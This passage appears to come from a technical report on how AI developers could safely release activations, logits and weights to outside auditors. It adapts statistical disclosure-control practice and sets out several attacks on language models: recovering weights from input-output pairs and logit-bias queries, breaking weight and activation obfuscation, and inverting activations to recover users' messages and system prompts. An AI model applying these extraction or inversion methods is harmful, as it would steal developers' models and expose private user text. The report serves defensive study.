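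The researchers first tested whether the settings alone could predict risk before training. They defined the riskiest fifth of the combinations of settings as high risk and derived simple rules to identify them from one dataset of 1,776 intensive-care patients. One rule flagged decision trees that could grow more than seven levels deep, with leaves of seven records or fewer and few limits on further splitting. On the other five datasets, the rules classified between 89% and 97% of the combinations correctly.

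These figures are less impressive than they look, because calling everything low risk would be right 80% of the time. More informatively, the rules flagged 78% to 98% of the high-risk combinations, depending on the method and dataset, and 68% to 92% of their warnings were correct. Avoiding the flagged settings also reduced model accuracy only slightly. For random forests on one dataset, it lowered the best achievable accuracy score by 0.005 and the attack's score by 0.13, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

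Preen and Smith then applied the structural checks to the trained models. Nearly every model that failed the combined check also had a non-zero attack score, but so did many models that passed. Preen and Smith concluded that structural risk is a sufficient but not a necessary sign of vulnerability.

"Sufficient" is too strong a word here, since a non-zero score can be due to chance. When the researchers counted only the members an attacker could identify while wrongly flagging very few non-members, 451 of the 73,600 combinations gave a statistically significant result, and 97 did under a stricter limit. Among those, the models that failed the structural check were no more exposed than the others. A different measure, which compares the records the attacker was most and least sure about, gave significant results far more often. Even using only the top and bottom 0.1% of records, it gave significant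 results for more than 90% of the models that failed the check and more than 55% of those that passed. It is therefore reasonable to refuse to release a model that fails the check, but passing is not enough to justify release.

The study did not include neural networks. The degrees-of-freedom check would work poorly on them, because it would reject any network with more weights than training examples, whether or not the network had memorised anything.

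### From recommendations to facility rules

GRAIMATTER, a British project, published the first broad guidance in September 2022 through DARE UK, a national research programme. Members of the team had earlier interviewed people at 20 facilities, 14 of them in the UK, and found that none had a mature process for checking models. They had also looked for data breaches caused by trained models and found none, so the recommendations were a precaution.

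GRAIMATTER proposed that facilities refuse nearest-neighbour models and support vector machines in their standard form, run simulated attacks on other models, and have someone inspect the training code. If a model was too risky to release, the facility could keep it on a secure server and let outsiders send it a limited number of queries.

Several members of that team later developed RELEASE-AI. Its *Practical guide to Artificial Intelligence risks and mitigations for Trusted Research Environments* (2025) groups models by the type of output they produce, as a counterpart to the statbarns. One group is models that store records, for which a facility can either anonymise the training data or allow only controlled queries. For some other groups, the guide says only simulated attacks can estimate the risk.

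*How to safely RELEASE-AI models* (Crespi-Boixader, Li and colleagues, July 2026) sets out the full framework in 28 statements covering a project from design to release. Each statement has a priority (must, should or could) and a person responsible for it. The framework also places projects in tiers by how likely an attack is and how severe a leak would be. Presumably a model trained on psychiatric records and bound for a public website would face more scrutiny than one trained on appointment times for use in a single hospital. Statistical output checking mostly relies on the other four of the Five Safes, such as the vetting of researchers, to address the likelihood of an attack, which is harder to justify for a model that strangers can go on attacking for years.

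Facilities still disagree about whether to release models at all. The Eastern England Secure Data Environment's *Eastern England SDE Researcher Model Disclosure Control SOP* (March 2026) tells researchers to use both parts of SACRO-ML. Checkers then decide from the results whether to release the model, ask for changes or refuse. Dundee's facility takes a similar approach. According to HIC Services' *Disclosure control of AI/ML models*, its staff attack each model with full access to the model's parameters and write a report.

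UK LLC, which links health and other records to long-running population studies, never allows AI models to leave. Its May 2026 policy also forbids researchers from bringing in pre-trained models. UK LLC expects to revise the policy as practice develops elsewhere. It mentions a working group on AI risk as one source of such practice, but DARE UK's *AI Risk Evaluation Community Group* page now lists that group as archived.

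Dementias Platform UK's *Safeguarding Patient Privacy in AI Development* reports that data owners at the platform's workshops felt simulated attacks gave enough assurance to release a model. The platform still decided to minimize the need for such releases.

### When a model counts as anonymous

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, does not apply to anonymous information. Whether it applies to a model trained on personal data therefore depends on whether the model is itself anonymous. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national data protection authorities, took up this question in December 2024 at the request of the Irish authority.

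In *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the EDPB concludes that models trained on personal data are not always anonymous, because personal information may remain "absorbed" in the weights. It considers a model anonymous only if, for every person in the training data, there is an "insignificant" likelihood that someone could extract personal data about that person directly from the model or obtain it through queries, even by accident. The EDPB sets no numerical threshold for "insignificant".

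An authority must consider every method that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, including its cost, the technology available and what else its user might know. It must also consider direct access to the model, so a developer can't rely only on the limits of a chat window. The test applies to each person separately, so a low average risk isn't enough.

The EDPB has no authority over British facilities, though DARE UK had already warned in 2022 that data protection law might apply to a trained model. The EDPB's opinion is about whole models, but it relies on a definition of personal data that covers any information about an identifiable person, however it is encoded. That definition could also cover a probe or a file of activations.

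### What the weights reveal about the training data

A model's weights can also show what kind of data its developer trained it on, even if nobody can extract a record from them. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (Morris, Yin and colleagues, 2025) studied an attacker who has versions of a language model from before and after fine-tuning, but not the fine-tuning data. Many companies publish both versions.

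Let *θ*₀ be the weights before fine-tuning and *θ*₁ the weights after it. The difference, *θ*₁ − *θ*₀, shows the direction in which the secret data moved the model. The attacker takes a large collection of public texts and calculates Δ(*x*), the change that training on each text *x* would make to the weights. The attacker then looks for a set of texts *S* that makes

Σ Δ(*x*)·(*θ*₁ − *θ*₀), summed over the texts in *S*,

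as large as possible. Together, these texts would push the model roughly where the secret data pushed it.

In one test, the secret data was 10,000 news articles on four topics. The fine-tuned model sorted public Wikipedia passages into the same topics, and the attacker selected 1,000 of them to train a new model. The new model classified 80% of news articles correctly, compared with 65% for a model trained on randomly chosen passages and 88% for one trained on the real data. The gain was smaller for film reviews, where the three figures were 64%, 55% and 81%.

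In the news test, the attacker recovered a workable substitute for the secret articles but none of the articles themselves. This is more a commercial loss than a privacy breach, and it resembles what Hurel and colleagues call capability reconstruction. A membership test would not detect it. The attack comes closer to exposing records when the secret texts are also public. As Morris and colleagues mixed more of the real training data into the public collection, the texts the attack selected became more similar to that data, which suggests that an attacker could identify some of the documents a developer had used.

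### What an audit can borrow

SACRO-ML measures what a reader could learn from a result more directly than a minimum count does. The checker of an audit could do the same when the auditor has analysed real users' conversations. The checker would give a test attacker the proposed release and a mixture of conversations, some from the analysis and some that the developer had held back, and the attacker would try to tell which were which. If the attacker did no better than guessing, the checker would have better evidence than a count of conversations. This test is proposed by analogy with what the facilities do and is not an established practice for audits.

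Such a test would take little compute for small outputs. An auditor can easily refit a probe with 4,097 coefficients 100 times, whereas nobody could afford to train a leading language model another 100 times to supply LiRA with shadow models. The number of outputs to review is a bigger obstacle. Ritchie and colleagues point out that researchers rarely ask to export a model, so a facility has time for a long review of each request. An auditor, however, might want hundreds of attribution maps from a single week's work.

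The facilities offer much less help with protecting the model itself, because they treat only the records as secret. When a model passes its tests, the researcher leaves with all of its weights, which would be the theft an AI developer fears. Keeping the model on a server and allowing only queries would protect the weights better, but would limit the auditor to black-box access again.

The membership test has no direct equivalent for weights either, because a model has only one set of them. A checker would have to measure something else, such as how many weights an attacker could calculate from the release, or how much the release would improve an imitation of the model.

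## Activations and logits as equations that reveal the weights

Each released pair of a layer's input and output gives equations that narrow down what the layer's weights can be, and with enough pairs a recipient can calculate them. A checker who wants to protect the weights can count these equations, but counting records won't protect them.

### Solving for a layer

The simplest part of a network is a linear layer, which multiplies its input vector *x* by a weight matrix *W* to get *y* = *Wx*. Take a tiny one with two inputs and one output, so that *y* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂. An auditor releases the inputs and outputs for two tokens. One has the input (1, 2) and the output 8, and the other has the input (3, 1) and the output 9. The recipient can write

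*w*₁ + 2*w*₂ = 8
3*w*₁ + *w*₂ = 9

and the only solution is *w*₁ = 2 and *w*₂ = 3. If the other token's input had been (2, 4), its output would have been 16, and its equation would have been the first one doubled. The inputs must therefore be linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others.

The same algebra works at full size. Suppose *W* turns 4,096 numbers into 16,384, which takes 67.1 million weights. Each output has its own row of 4,096 weights, and each token position gives one equation about every row. After 4,096 positions with linearly independent inputs, every row has as many equations as unknowns. If the columns of *X* and *Y* hold the inputs and outputs, then *Y* = *WX* and

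*W* = *YX*⁻¹.

In English, 4,096 tokens is roughly 3,000 words. The auditor with 400 transcripts of 1,000 tokens each has nearly a hundred times as many positions as this calculation needs.

How easily an auditor can work out the weights from activations depends on where in the model the activations were recorded. A layer of a typical language model has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. In its basic form, the feed-forward block widens the vector with one matrix, applies a simple non-linear function to each number, and narrows the vector again with another matrix. Activations recorded inside the block give linear equations in the entries of those matrices. The vectors that pass from one layer to the next have been through all of these steps, so it is harder to work out the weights from them.

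The non-linear function offers little protection if a recipient can reverse it. *Finite Probes Suffice* (Sarangi, Sverdlov and colleagues, 2026) studies how many inputs it takes to identify a network. Its purpose is to predict a network's properties, not to steal the network, but its proof contains a method for recovering the weights. If the functions are smooth and reversible, the recipient can undo them and solve the linear equations layer by layer. With the activations of every layer, one more input than the width of the widest layer is enough, apart from exceptional cases. With only the final outputs, the guarantee requires 2*q* + 1 inputs for a network with *q* weights. For a network with 67.1 million weights and a widest layer of 16,384, that is 16,385 inputs with the activations and about 134 million with only the final outputs.

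The result doesn't cover ReLU, a common function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Sarangi and colleagues show that two ReLU networks can agree on any finite set of inputs and differ somewhere in between. Sarangi and colleagues can still guarantee a close approximation, and access to the hidden layers reduces the number of inputs needed.

### Logits without activations

If the auditor releases outputs but not inputs, the recipient can't determine *W* itself. For any invertible matrix *G*,

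*WX* = (*WG*⁻¹)(*GX*),

so a layer with the weights *WG*⁻¹ and the inputs *GX* would produce exactly the same outputs. The recipient learns *W* only up to an unknown linear transformation. But the outputs still disclose the layer's input width. Each output is a weighted sum of the 4,096 columns of *W*, so no more than 4,096 outputs can be linearly independent, and the recipient can count how many are.

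In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used logits to attack commercial models and recover information about the last matrix, *U*, which turns the final activation into logits. They sent a model random prompts, put the logits in a table with one row per prompt, and calculated the table's singular values, which measure how much the rows vary in each independent direction. For Pythia 1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048, the number of sizeable singular values stopped growing at 2,048 however many prompts they added. The calculation therefore reveals the model's width, and it also gives *U* up to a linear transformation.

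Commercial services did not hand out logits. OpenAI's returned the log-probabilities of the five likeliest tokens and let customers add a bias to any token's logit. Carlini and colleagues added a large bias *B* to four tokens at a time, which pushed them into the top five beside the model's usual favourite. If *y*ᵢ is the log-probability of a boosted token and *y*ᵣ that of the favourite, their logits differ by

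*z*ᵢ − *z*ᵣ = *y*ᵢ − *y*ᵣ − *B*.

By repeating this across the vocabulary, they recovered every token's logit relative to that of the most likely token, at four logits per query. They tested the attack on five OpenAI models with the company's permission.

| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
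| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed all five widths. The researchers recovered the matrices of ada and babbage almost exactly, apart from the unknown transformation, but did not extract the other three, to protect the weights.

OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. Carlini and colleagues had suggested defenses such as adding noise to the logits or refusing requests that combine a bias with log-probabilities. They also considered limiting the number of biased queries per prompt, but noted that a limit based on the model's width would reveal it.

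These restrictions don't help when the evaluator gets logits directly, as in the grey-box access that Charnock and colleagues describe. With a vocabulary of 50,000 and a width of 4,096, logits from 4,096 suitable token positions would determine *U* up to an unknown transformation. *U* has 205 million weights and the transformation has 16.8 million entries, so releasing those logits would leave only about 8% of the unknowns undetermined. If the auditor also released the final activations for the same tokens, the two together would determine *U* completely.

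Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for a stolen last layer and no obvious way to recover the layer before it. Logits may be more useful for imitating a model than for recovering its weights. In *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) built tables of logits for many combinations of prompts and responses, and found that a small number of independent directions accounted for most of each table. They could generate a response to one prompt by combining the model's outputs on unrelated, sometimes nonsensical, prompts. Checking that prompts look harmless would therefore be a weak safeguard for releasing logits. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025) turns the same regularity into a formal assumption under which an algorithm can provably learn a model.

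### Rounding, sampling and skipping layers

Rounding makes every equation slightly wrong, but a recipient with spare equations can average out the errors. The standard method is least squares, which finds the weights with the smallest total squared error:

*W* ≈ *YX*ᵀ(*XX*ᵀ)⁻¹.

If the rounding errors in the outputs are unrelated to one another, collecting four times as many tokens roughly halves the error in the estimated weights. The same is true of random noise that a developer adds deliberately. Some modern encryption relies on the difficulty of solving noisy linear equations, but in arithmetic that wraps around like the hours on a clock. Activations don't wrap around, and without wrap-around, least squares can solve the equations under mild conditions, as Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) note in *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure*.

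An auditor might instead release a random sample of the coordinates. Suppose the release contains the full inputs for 400,000 tokens but only 1% of the 16,384 outputs. If the software picks the same 164 outputs for every token, the recipient can recover those 164 rows of *W*, or about 670,000 weights, but gets no equations for the rest. If it picks a fresh 1% for each token, the recipient gets about 4,000 equations for every row, just short of the 4,096 needed to solve for it. A slightly larger audit would reveal the whole matrix. A fixed sample is therefore safer for the weights as a whole, although it reveals the sampled rows.

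Leaving out some of the inputs hinders the recipient more, because the missing inputs still affect every output. But if different inputs are left out for different tokens, the recipient can estimate how each pair of numbers varies together and calculate *W* from those estimates, though this takes many more tokens.

The auditor could also release layers that are far apart, such as 10 and 20. The equations between them are then no longer linear, and many different sets of weights could fit. The release could still help someone build a substitute for the layers in between. *Ghosted Layers* (2026) describes a way to repair a model after somebody has removed a block of its layers. The method records the vectors that enter the block and the vectors that leave it. If the rows of *X* are the entering vectors and the rows of *D* are the changes the block makes to them, it solves

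(*X*ᵀ*X* + *εI*)*M* = *X*ᵀ*D*

for *M*, where *ε* is a small number that keeps the calculation stable and *I* is the identity matrix. The single matrix *M* then takes the place of the missing layers. It contains none of their weights and can only approximate what they did, though a network trained on the same pairs, such as a transcoder, might copy them more closely.

### Why recovery is harder in practice

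Real activations are often nearly linearly dependent. Carlini and colleagues found that GPT-2 Small, which has a nominal width of 768, effectively uses only 757 dimensions. In *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, Golden (2025) computed the linear map that several open models apply to a given input and found that it operates in an extremely low-dimensional subspace. If the inputs hardly vary in some direction, the recipient must divide by a very small number to recover the weights for that direction, which magnifies any rounding error.

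This does more to stop a thief from recovering the exact weights than from building a usable copy of the model. If ordinary text hardly uses a direction, errors in the weights for that direction have little effect on how the layer handles such text, so a thief could end up with a matrix that is wrong in many entries but still works.

Precision matters more when the recipient doesn't have the intermediate values inside the feed-forward block. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation*, Shi and Fu (2026) attacked a type of block used in many current models, which applies two matrices to the input in parallel and multiplies the results together. They chose the block's input vectors and saw only its outputs. They changed the input slightly in several directions and measured how the output curved to find candidate rows of one matrix. They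 then compared the responses to *x* and −*x* to work out the sizes and signs of those rows and fit the remaining weights.

With 64-bit arithmetic, this worked very well on six layers of Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model. The rebuilt blocks had a typical error below 0.001%, and 84% to 97% of the recovered weights in each matrix were within one rounding step of the stored value. Shi and Fu recovered only 128 of the 1,024 output rows. When they ran one layer in the 16-bit format that such models normally use, the typical error rose to 4.6%, and only about 2% of the recovered weights were exactly right.

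The attacks took between 9.9 and 28.5 million queries per block, and each query needed a vector chosen by the attacker. Ordinary customers can't insert a vector into the middle of a model, but an auditor who steers the model does something similar, because steering adds chosen vectors to the activations. So a checker should be stricter about activations recorded while the auditor's code was altering the model than about activations from plain text.

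Attention makes the problem harder again because each output depends on several tokens. Sarangi and colleagues avoid this by starting with single-token inputs. The layer divides its attention among the available tokens, so a lone token gets all of it and the calculation becomes linear. Longer inputs then reveal how the layer divides its attention. For a width of 4,096 and 32 attention heads (parallel copies of the mechanism), their formula gives 266,241 specially chosen inputs of up to 129 tokens each. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) examines recovering the weights from outputs alone, in a simplified setting that, according to the paper, has no immediate implications.

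Sarangi and colleagues leave out the feed-forward blocks when they analyse attention, and Shi and Fu study a feed-forward block in isolation. Neither team recovers a complete layer of a language model from the vectors that pass between layers. The 4,096-position calculation describes a realistic threat when an auditor releases both the inputs and outputs of a single matrix, but it is a cautious estimate of the risk when the activations are taken between layers.

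### Disguising the numbers

A developer might hope to release more by scrambling the numbers first. Several teams have tried this with the weights, so that customers could run a model on their own machines but not copy it.

The designers of TaylorMLP, a scheme from 2024, replaced each weight *w* in part of the feed-forward block with a series of products:

*w*·*a*₁, *w*·*a*₂/2, *w*·*a*₃/6, and so on.

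Here *a*₁, *a*₂ and *a*₃ are successive derivatives of the block's non-linear function at a hidden point *s*. A user can calculate the block's output from these products, though more slowly than from the weights. *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) shows that dividing one product by another cancels *w* and leaves a ratio such as *a*₁/*a*₂. This ratio depends only on *s*, so a standard numerical method can usually find *s*. Dividing the first product by *a*₁ then gives *w*.

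They recovered all 2.83 billion of the disguised weights in Llama-2-13B to within 1%. This took 571 seconds on a computer with no graphics processor and cost an estimated $0.22. On four models from the OPT family, they recovered at least 99.76% of the weights and missed the rest because the divisions became numerically unstable.

Other schemes keep a small secret in a protected processor and send disguised weights to a faster chip that the customer controls. ArrowCloak rescales each column of the weights, adds a multiple of one shared secret vector, and shuffles the columns. Liu and colleagues found the shared vector by looking for what the columns had in common, then removed it. They could then match at least 99.92% of the columns to those of the public model on which the private model was based. The classifiers they rebuilt gave the same answer as the originals on 94% to 99.5% of test inputs.

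Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, attacked systems that hide activations by adding random noise. Generating new noise for every activation is slow, so these systems mix a fixed set of *K* stored noise vectors in random proportions. All the noise then lies in the same *K* dimensions, and an attacker who collects enough masked activations can find those dimensions and cancel them. The attack recovered one layer's secrets from LLaMA-3 8B in about six minutes. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (2026) presents a systematic attack on a family of such masking schemes, along with two additions meant to resist it.

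A checker should therefore give an auditor little credit for rotating, rescaling or shuffling activations before release. In most of these attacks, the disguise failed because it preserved a relationship detectable only across many released numbers.

### A maximum instead of a minimum

The threshold rule requires enough records behind each released figure. Protecting weights requires the opposite kind of rule, a limit on how many equations leave. The nearest precedent comes from the Federal Statistical Research Data Centers in the United States, where researchers use confidential government data. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Disclosure Avoidance Methods* (2023) sets two limits on the volume of results that a disclosure officer can approve without going to the bureau's review board:

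- The officer can approve up to 5,000 estimates from the same sample or closely related ones.
- The sample must contain at least 30 people, households or companies for every estimate.

A study of 60,000 people can therefore release 2,000 estimates. For studies of more than 150,000 people, the cap of 5,000 estimates is the tighter limit. Exceeding either limit leads to a review, not an automatic refusal.

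The bureau's reason is the risk of a database reconstruction attack, in which someone treats many published statistics as equations and solves them for the underlying records. Each estimate may be harmless by itself, but the risk rises as more estimates from the same records come out. The bureau therefore adds up requests over time. A corrected version of an earlier estimate counts again, and a density curve drawn through 40 points counts as 40 estimates. Reporting only an effect's sign and whether it is statistically significant generally adds nothing to the count. In an earlier edition, *Disclosure Avoidance Methods* (2021), the U.S. Census Bureau warns that officers will treat a request split into smaller ones as a single request.

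The following limits for model weights are drawn by analogy with these rules and are not established practice. Requiring 30 unknowns per equation would allow about 2.2 million equations for the 67.1-million-weight layer. Each token position gives 16,384 equations, so the auditor could release the layer's inputs and outputs for 136 positions, or about 100 words. The full set of 400 transcripts would be almost 3,000 times the limit.

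The ratio of 30 is not based on any property of neural networks, and the nominal width can overstate how many directions the activations vary in. If they vary strongly in only 500 directions, 136 positions could cover more than a quarter of them. The checker can measure this inside the protected environment by calculating the singular values of the activations, and lower the limit if the variation is concentrated in a few directions. A limit calculated from the width could reveal the width, so the developer should not publish it, just as agencies keep the *p* in their dominance rule secret. A flat limit for every model, such as 100 positions, would reveal nothing about the model.

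The limit should count the vectors released, not the tokens used to compute them. If an auditor averages the inputs and outputs of a linear layer over 200 transcripts, the averages still satisfy *y* = *Wx*, but they give only one equation for each row of *W*. Averaging therefore helps protect both the transcripts and the weights, because it combines more records in each released figure and releases fewer equations. Other results may need to count for more against the limit than their form suggests. For example, a probe trained to predict a neuron from the layer below can reproduce that neuron's weights.

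The count must also cover every auditor. If 31 auditors each received 136 different positions from the same layer, together they would hold 4,216, enough to solve for the matrix if they pooled or published their results. A new version of the model shouldn't reset the count if its weights have changed only slightly, because the old equations would still be nearly correct. The Census Bureau asks researchers to track their own releases but accepts that they may not know about everyone else's. An AI developer is better able to track them all, because every release passes through its own environment.

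Software can keep the count, but someone might tamper with it. In *Beyond Attestation*, Das (2026) proposes a release gate for logits, activations and other sensitive model information. Das argues that permission to compute something doesn't include permission to release it, so the gate checks whether each release is authorised and, where a cumulative limit applies, checks a running total. The design stores that total where an attacker couldn't reset it by restoring an old copy of the system. The proposal is an individual's draft, submitted to a standards body in September 2026, and its trial implementation lacks the hardware protection the design calls for. The draft covers how to enforce a limit but doesn't address how high it should be.

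### Keeping the two sides of a layer apart

A volume limit would block many useful releases, because an auditor often wants thousands of activations from one layer. A developer could instead release the activations on one side of a layer and withhold those on the other side for the same tokens. This is analogous to secondary suppression, which hides harmless table cells to protect sensitive ones, but it isn't an existing practice either.

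The rule has to apply across auditors, as secondary suppression has to apply across linked tables. Suppose one auditor publishes the inputs to a matrix for a set of public test questions, and another later publishes the outputs for the same questions. The model computes essentially the same activations whenever it processes the same text, so anyone can match the two files token by token and solve for the matrix. The developer would need a register of which text and which point in the model each release covers. The register should include logits too, because they are the outputs of *U*, whose inputs are the final activations.

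Releasing only a layer's inputs or only its outputs isn't always safe. Either one discloses the layer's width, and enough outputs disclose the weight matrix up to a linear transformation. A recipient may also be able to compute whichever one the developer withheld. If the developer built the model by lightly revising an open one, anyone can run the same text through the open model to get approximate inputs for every layer. They could then pair those inputs with the released outputs, so the developer would have to limit the outputs as well.

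## Activations as copies of the text that produced them

Someone who has a model's activations can often reconstruct the text the model was processing word for word. Researchers call this inversion. How much harm it does depends on whose text is recovered.

An activation vector of 4,096 numbers, at 16 bits per number, holds 65,536 bits. Identifying one token from a vocabulary of 128,000 takes about 17 bits, so a single vector could in principle record almost 4,000 tokens.

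Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that a standard language model almost certainly gives every text its own activation. For two different texts *s* and *s*′, let

*D*(*θ*) = ‖*r*(*s*, *θ*) − *r*(*s*′, *θ*)‖²

be the squared distance between the activations at their last tokens, where *θ* stands for all the model's weights. *D* is a very smooth function of the weights. A function this smooth is either zero everywhere or zero only on an infinitely thin set, like a curve drawn on a sheet of paper. *D* can't be zero everywhere, because some weights clearly separate the two texts, for example by making the last token attend to the first place where they differ. Developers start training from random weights, which have no chance of landing exactly on the curve, and the proof shows that training doesn't move them onto it.

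The proof treats activations as exact numbers, but computers round them, so the researchers also searched for different texts with matching activations. They compared about 5 billion pairs of texts in several open models and found no match, which they defined as a distance below 0.000001. In the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.62 apart.

### Rebuilding the text with the model

A text's last activation may identify the whole text, but nobody can try every possible text. The search becomes easy when an attacker has the activation for every token, because each activation depends only on that token and the ones before it. The attacker runs each token in the vocabulary through the model as a one-token text and keeps the one that reproduces the first activation. They then try every possible second token after it, and so on. With a vocabulary of 50,000, a 20-token text takes at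 most 1 million guesses, instead of 50,000²⁰.

Nikolaou and colleagues used gradients to decide which tokens to try first. They recovered every token in 100 prompts of 20 tokens each from GPT-2 Small's activations, in an average of 28 seconds per prompt. Trying tokens in random order took over an hour. They leave open how to recover a text efficiently from its last activation alone.

In *An Attack to Break Permutation-Based Private Third-Party Inference Schemes for LLMs*, Thomas, Zahran and colleagues (2025) used a language model to try the most plausible tokens first, which cut the search to about 100 guesses per token. They also allowed for small differences in activations between computers. On 1,000 web texts of up to 50 tokens, they recovered between 99.7% and 100% of the texts perfectly, depending on the layer and which of two open models they attacked.

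This attack requires only a way to compute activations for guessed texts, which an auditor may have even without the weight file. If the activations for a user's 50-token message left the protected environment, such an auditor could recover the message with about 5,000 guesses.

Deeper layers offer little protection. In *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Dong, Meng and colleagues (2025) searched for all the tokens at once by gradually adjusting a set of input vectors until the activations matched. On short prompts to Llama-2-7B, they recovered 53% of the prompts exactly from layer 2 but only 4% from layer 32, the last layer. Thomas and colleagues had almost perfect results at layer 26 of a similar model, so the text was probably still present in the deeper activations but harder to find with this search. Dong and colleagues also inverted a medical prompt of 4,112 tokens from the middle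 layer of Llama-3-8B, with an F1 score of 87 out of 100, which penalises both missing and wrong tokens.

The attacker can also tell whether an inversion has worked. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) recovered 97.5% of 10-token prompts exactly from the last layer of GPT-2. After a wrong guess, the later activations no longer matched, and the accumulated error was about ten orders of magnitude larger than for a correct recovery. Most mistakes were in common function words, and content words were recovered almost perfectly.

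### Rebuilding the text with a similar model or with examples

An attacker who can't run the model may be able to run a close relative of it. Dong and colleagues attacked a medical version of Llama-3-8B using the public original. They first trained the original to imitate the medical model's activations on about 9,500 public texts, then used it to reconstruct messages from the medical model's activations. The reconstructions scored 43 on messages about mental health and 30 on coding questions. Against Llama-3.1, a more heavily revised relative, the scores fell to 31 and 17.

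Another approach is to train a network that translates activations into text. Dai, Lu and Zhou (2025) tried this in *Stealing Training Data from Large Language Models in Decentralized Training*. In their setting, several computers fine-tune a model together, each holding some of the layers and passing activations to the next. The attacker controls one computer and wants to read the private training text. Dai and colleagues ran public text through the original model, trained a network to recover that text from the activations, and then applied the network to activations from the fine-tuning.

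The private data included invented personal records. Across three models, the attack used activations to recover 42% to 62% of email addresses, 16% to 42% of phone numbers and at least 95% of birthdays without error. Prompting the fine-tuned models for the same details disclosed far less, recovering at most 18% of the email addresses and 1% of the phone numbers. The attack depended on fine-tuning changing the earlier layers' activations very little, and it almost completely failed when the attacker's network had a different architecture from the target model.

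Dong and colleagues' last attack required only examples of text paired with the target's activations, not a related model. They trained a small translation model on such pairs from Llama-3.1-8B, and it exactly recovered 61% of new prompts that averaged 26 tokens and resembled the training examples. For longer texts, they trained it on the 9,500 general requests. Applied to a 70-billion-parameter model, this version scored 91 on mental-health messages but only 60 on coding questions, which were less like its training examples. It sometimes left out whole sentences. *Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks* (2025) reports similar variation, with two attacks recovering over 90% of the text and a third recovering over 50% in most cases.

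Dong and colleagues name a third-party safety auditor as a possible attacker. An audit produces the necessary pairs of text and activations because the auditor knows the text of every prompt it wrote. Activations on those prompts could help someone invert a later release of activations from users' conversations. As with differencing, the checker has to consider the two releases together.

Logits need the same care as activations because they can also reveal the text that produced them. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) shows how to recover the final activation, up to a linear transformation, from a model's next-token probabilities. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches a proof that different texts almost certainly produce different probabilities too. Dong and colleagues tested an earlier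 method that works from logits and found that it recovered 25% of their short prompts exactly.

### Whose text it is

An auditor who wrote the prompts learns nothing new about them by inverting the activations. But if the activations are released publicly, anyone who can invert them gets the test questions, and a developer could then train on those questions. The activations may also cover text that the auditor didn't write. Developers often put a system prompt (a set of standing instructions) before the user's text, and some hide the model's chain of thought. Activations recorded at those tokens could disclose both. The simplest precaution is to run the tests without a confidential system prompt and leave out the activations for any hidden reasoning.

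Inverting activations from users' conversations can expose names, symptoms or anything else people told the model. Nikolaou and colleagues argue that whoever stores or transmits such activations should have the same data-protection obligations as for the text. They note that Hamburg's data protection commissioner argued in 2024 that a language model's weights are not personal data. That argument concerns what the weights retain of the training data, and doesn't cover activations computed from a user's message.

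Training documents raise the same concern when they are private or licensed. Even if a document is public, activations labelled as coming from the training data reveal that the developer trained on it.

For these two sources, the closest statistical equivalent of an activation is a record. Statistical agencies call files of individual records microdata and handle them separately from tables and averages, usually by removing or blurring details or by restricting who may use them. Treating activations as microdata is this report's analogy, not an established practice. Under the threshold rule, each vector in a file of 100,000 activations comes from one conversation, so none of them meets a threshold of ten, however large the file is. Many activations from the same conversation count as one record, just as a family counts as one observation in a table.

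### Testing whether a document was in the training data

Activations on the auditor's own prompts may disclose training data in another way. The auditor could prompt the model with a newspaper article and look in the activations for signs that the model had trained on it, which would be a form of membership inference.

Several methods examine a model's internals instead of measuring its errors. *LUMIA* (2024) trains linear probes on activations to distinguish training texts from others. *AttenMIA* (2026) uses attention patterns, on the theory that they differ for text the model was trained on. The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes memTrace, which combines attention patterns with changes in activations during processing.

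A probe's high accuracy on a benchmark may not show that it can detect which documents a model trained on. Outside researchers seldom have a random sample of documents that a developer held back from training, so some benchmarks compare articles written before the model's training ended with articles written afterwards. The later articles mention newer people and events, so a probe can succeed by detecting the date. If the two sets differ in topic, it can also succeed by detecting the topic. Activations represent topics and dates well, so such a probe could score highly even on a model that had trained on neither set.

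A developer can run a fairer test because it knows what it trained on. It could check how well a probe on activations separates training documents from held-back documents of the same kind and date, and compare the probe with a classifier that reads only the text. If the classifier does as well, the probe's result is not evidence that activations disclose membership in the training data. Even if the probe does better, the developer should compare it with a test based on the model's errors, which an auditor who receives logits can already calculate.

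### Rounding, shuffling and noise

Rounding activations is unlikely to hide the text. Even at one bit per number, a vector would hold 4,096 bits, far more than the 17 needed to choose the next token. The closest experiments rounded the model's weights, which changes the activations indirectly. Nikolaou and colleagues recovered every token of 50 ten-token prompts from each of two models with 4-bit weights. Dong and colleagues found that 4-bit weights had almost no effect on how well the text could be recovered.

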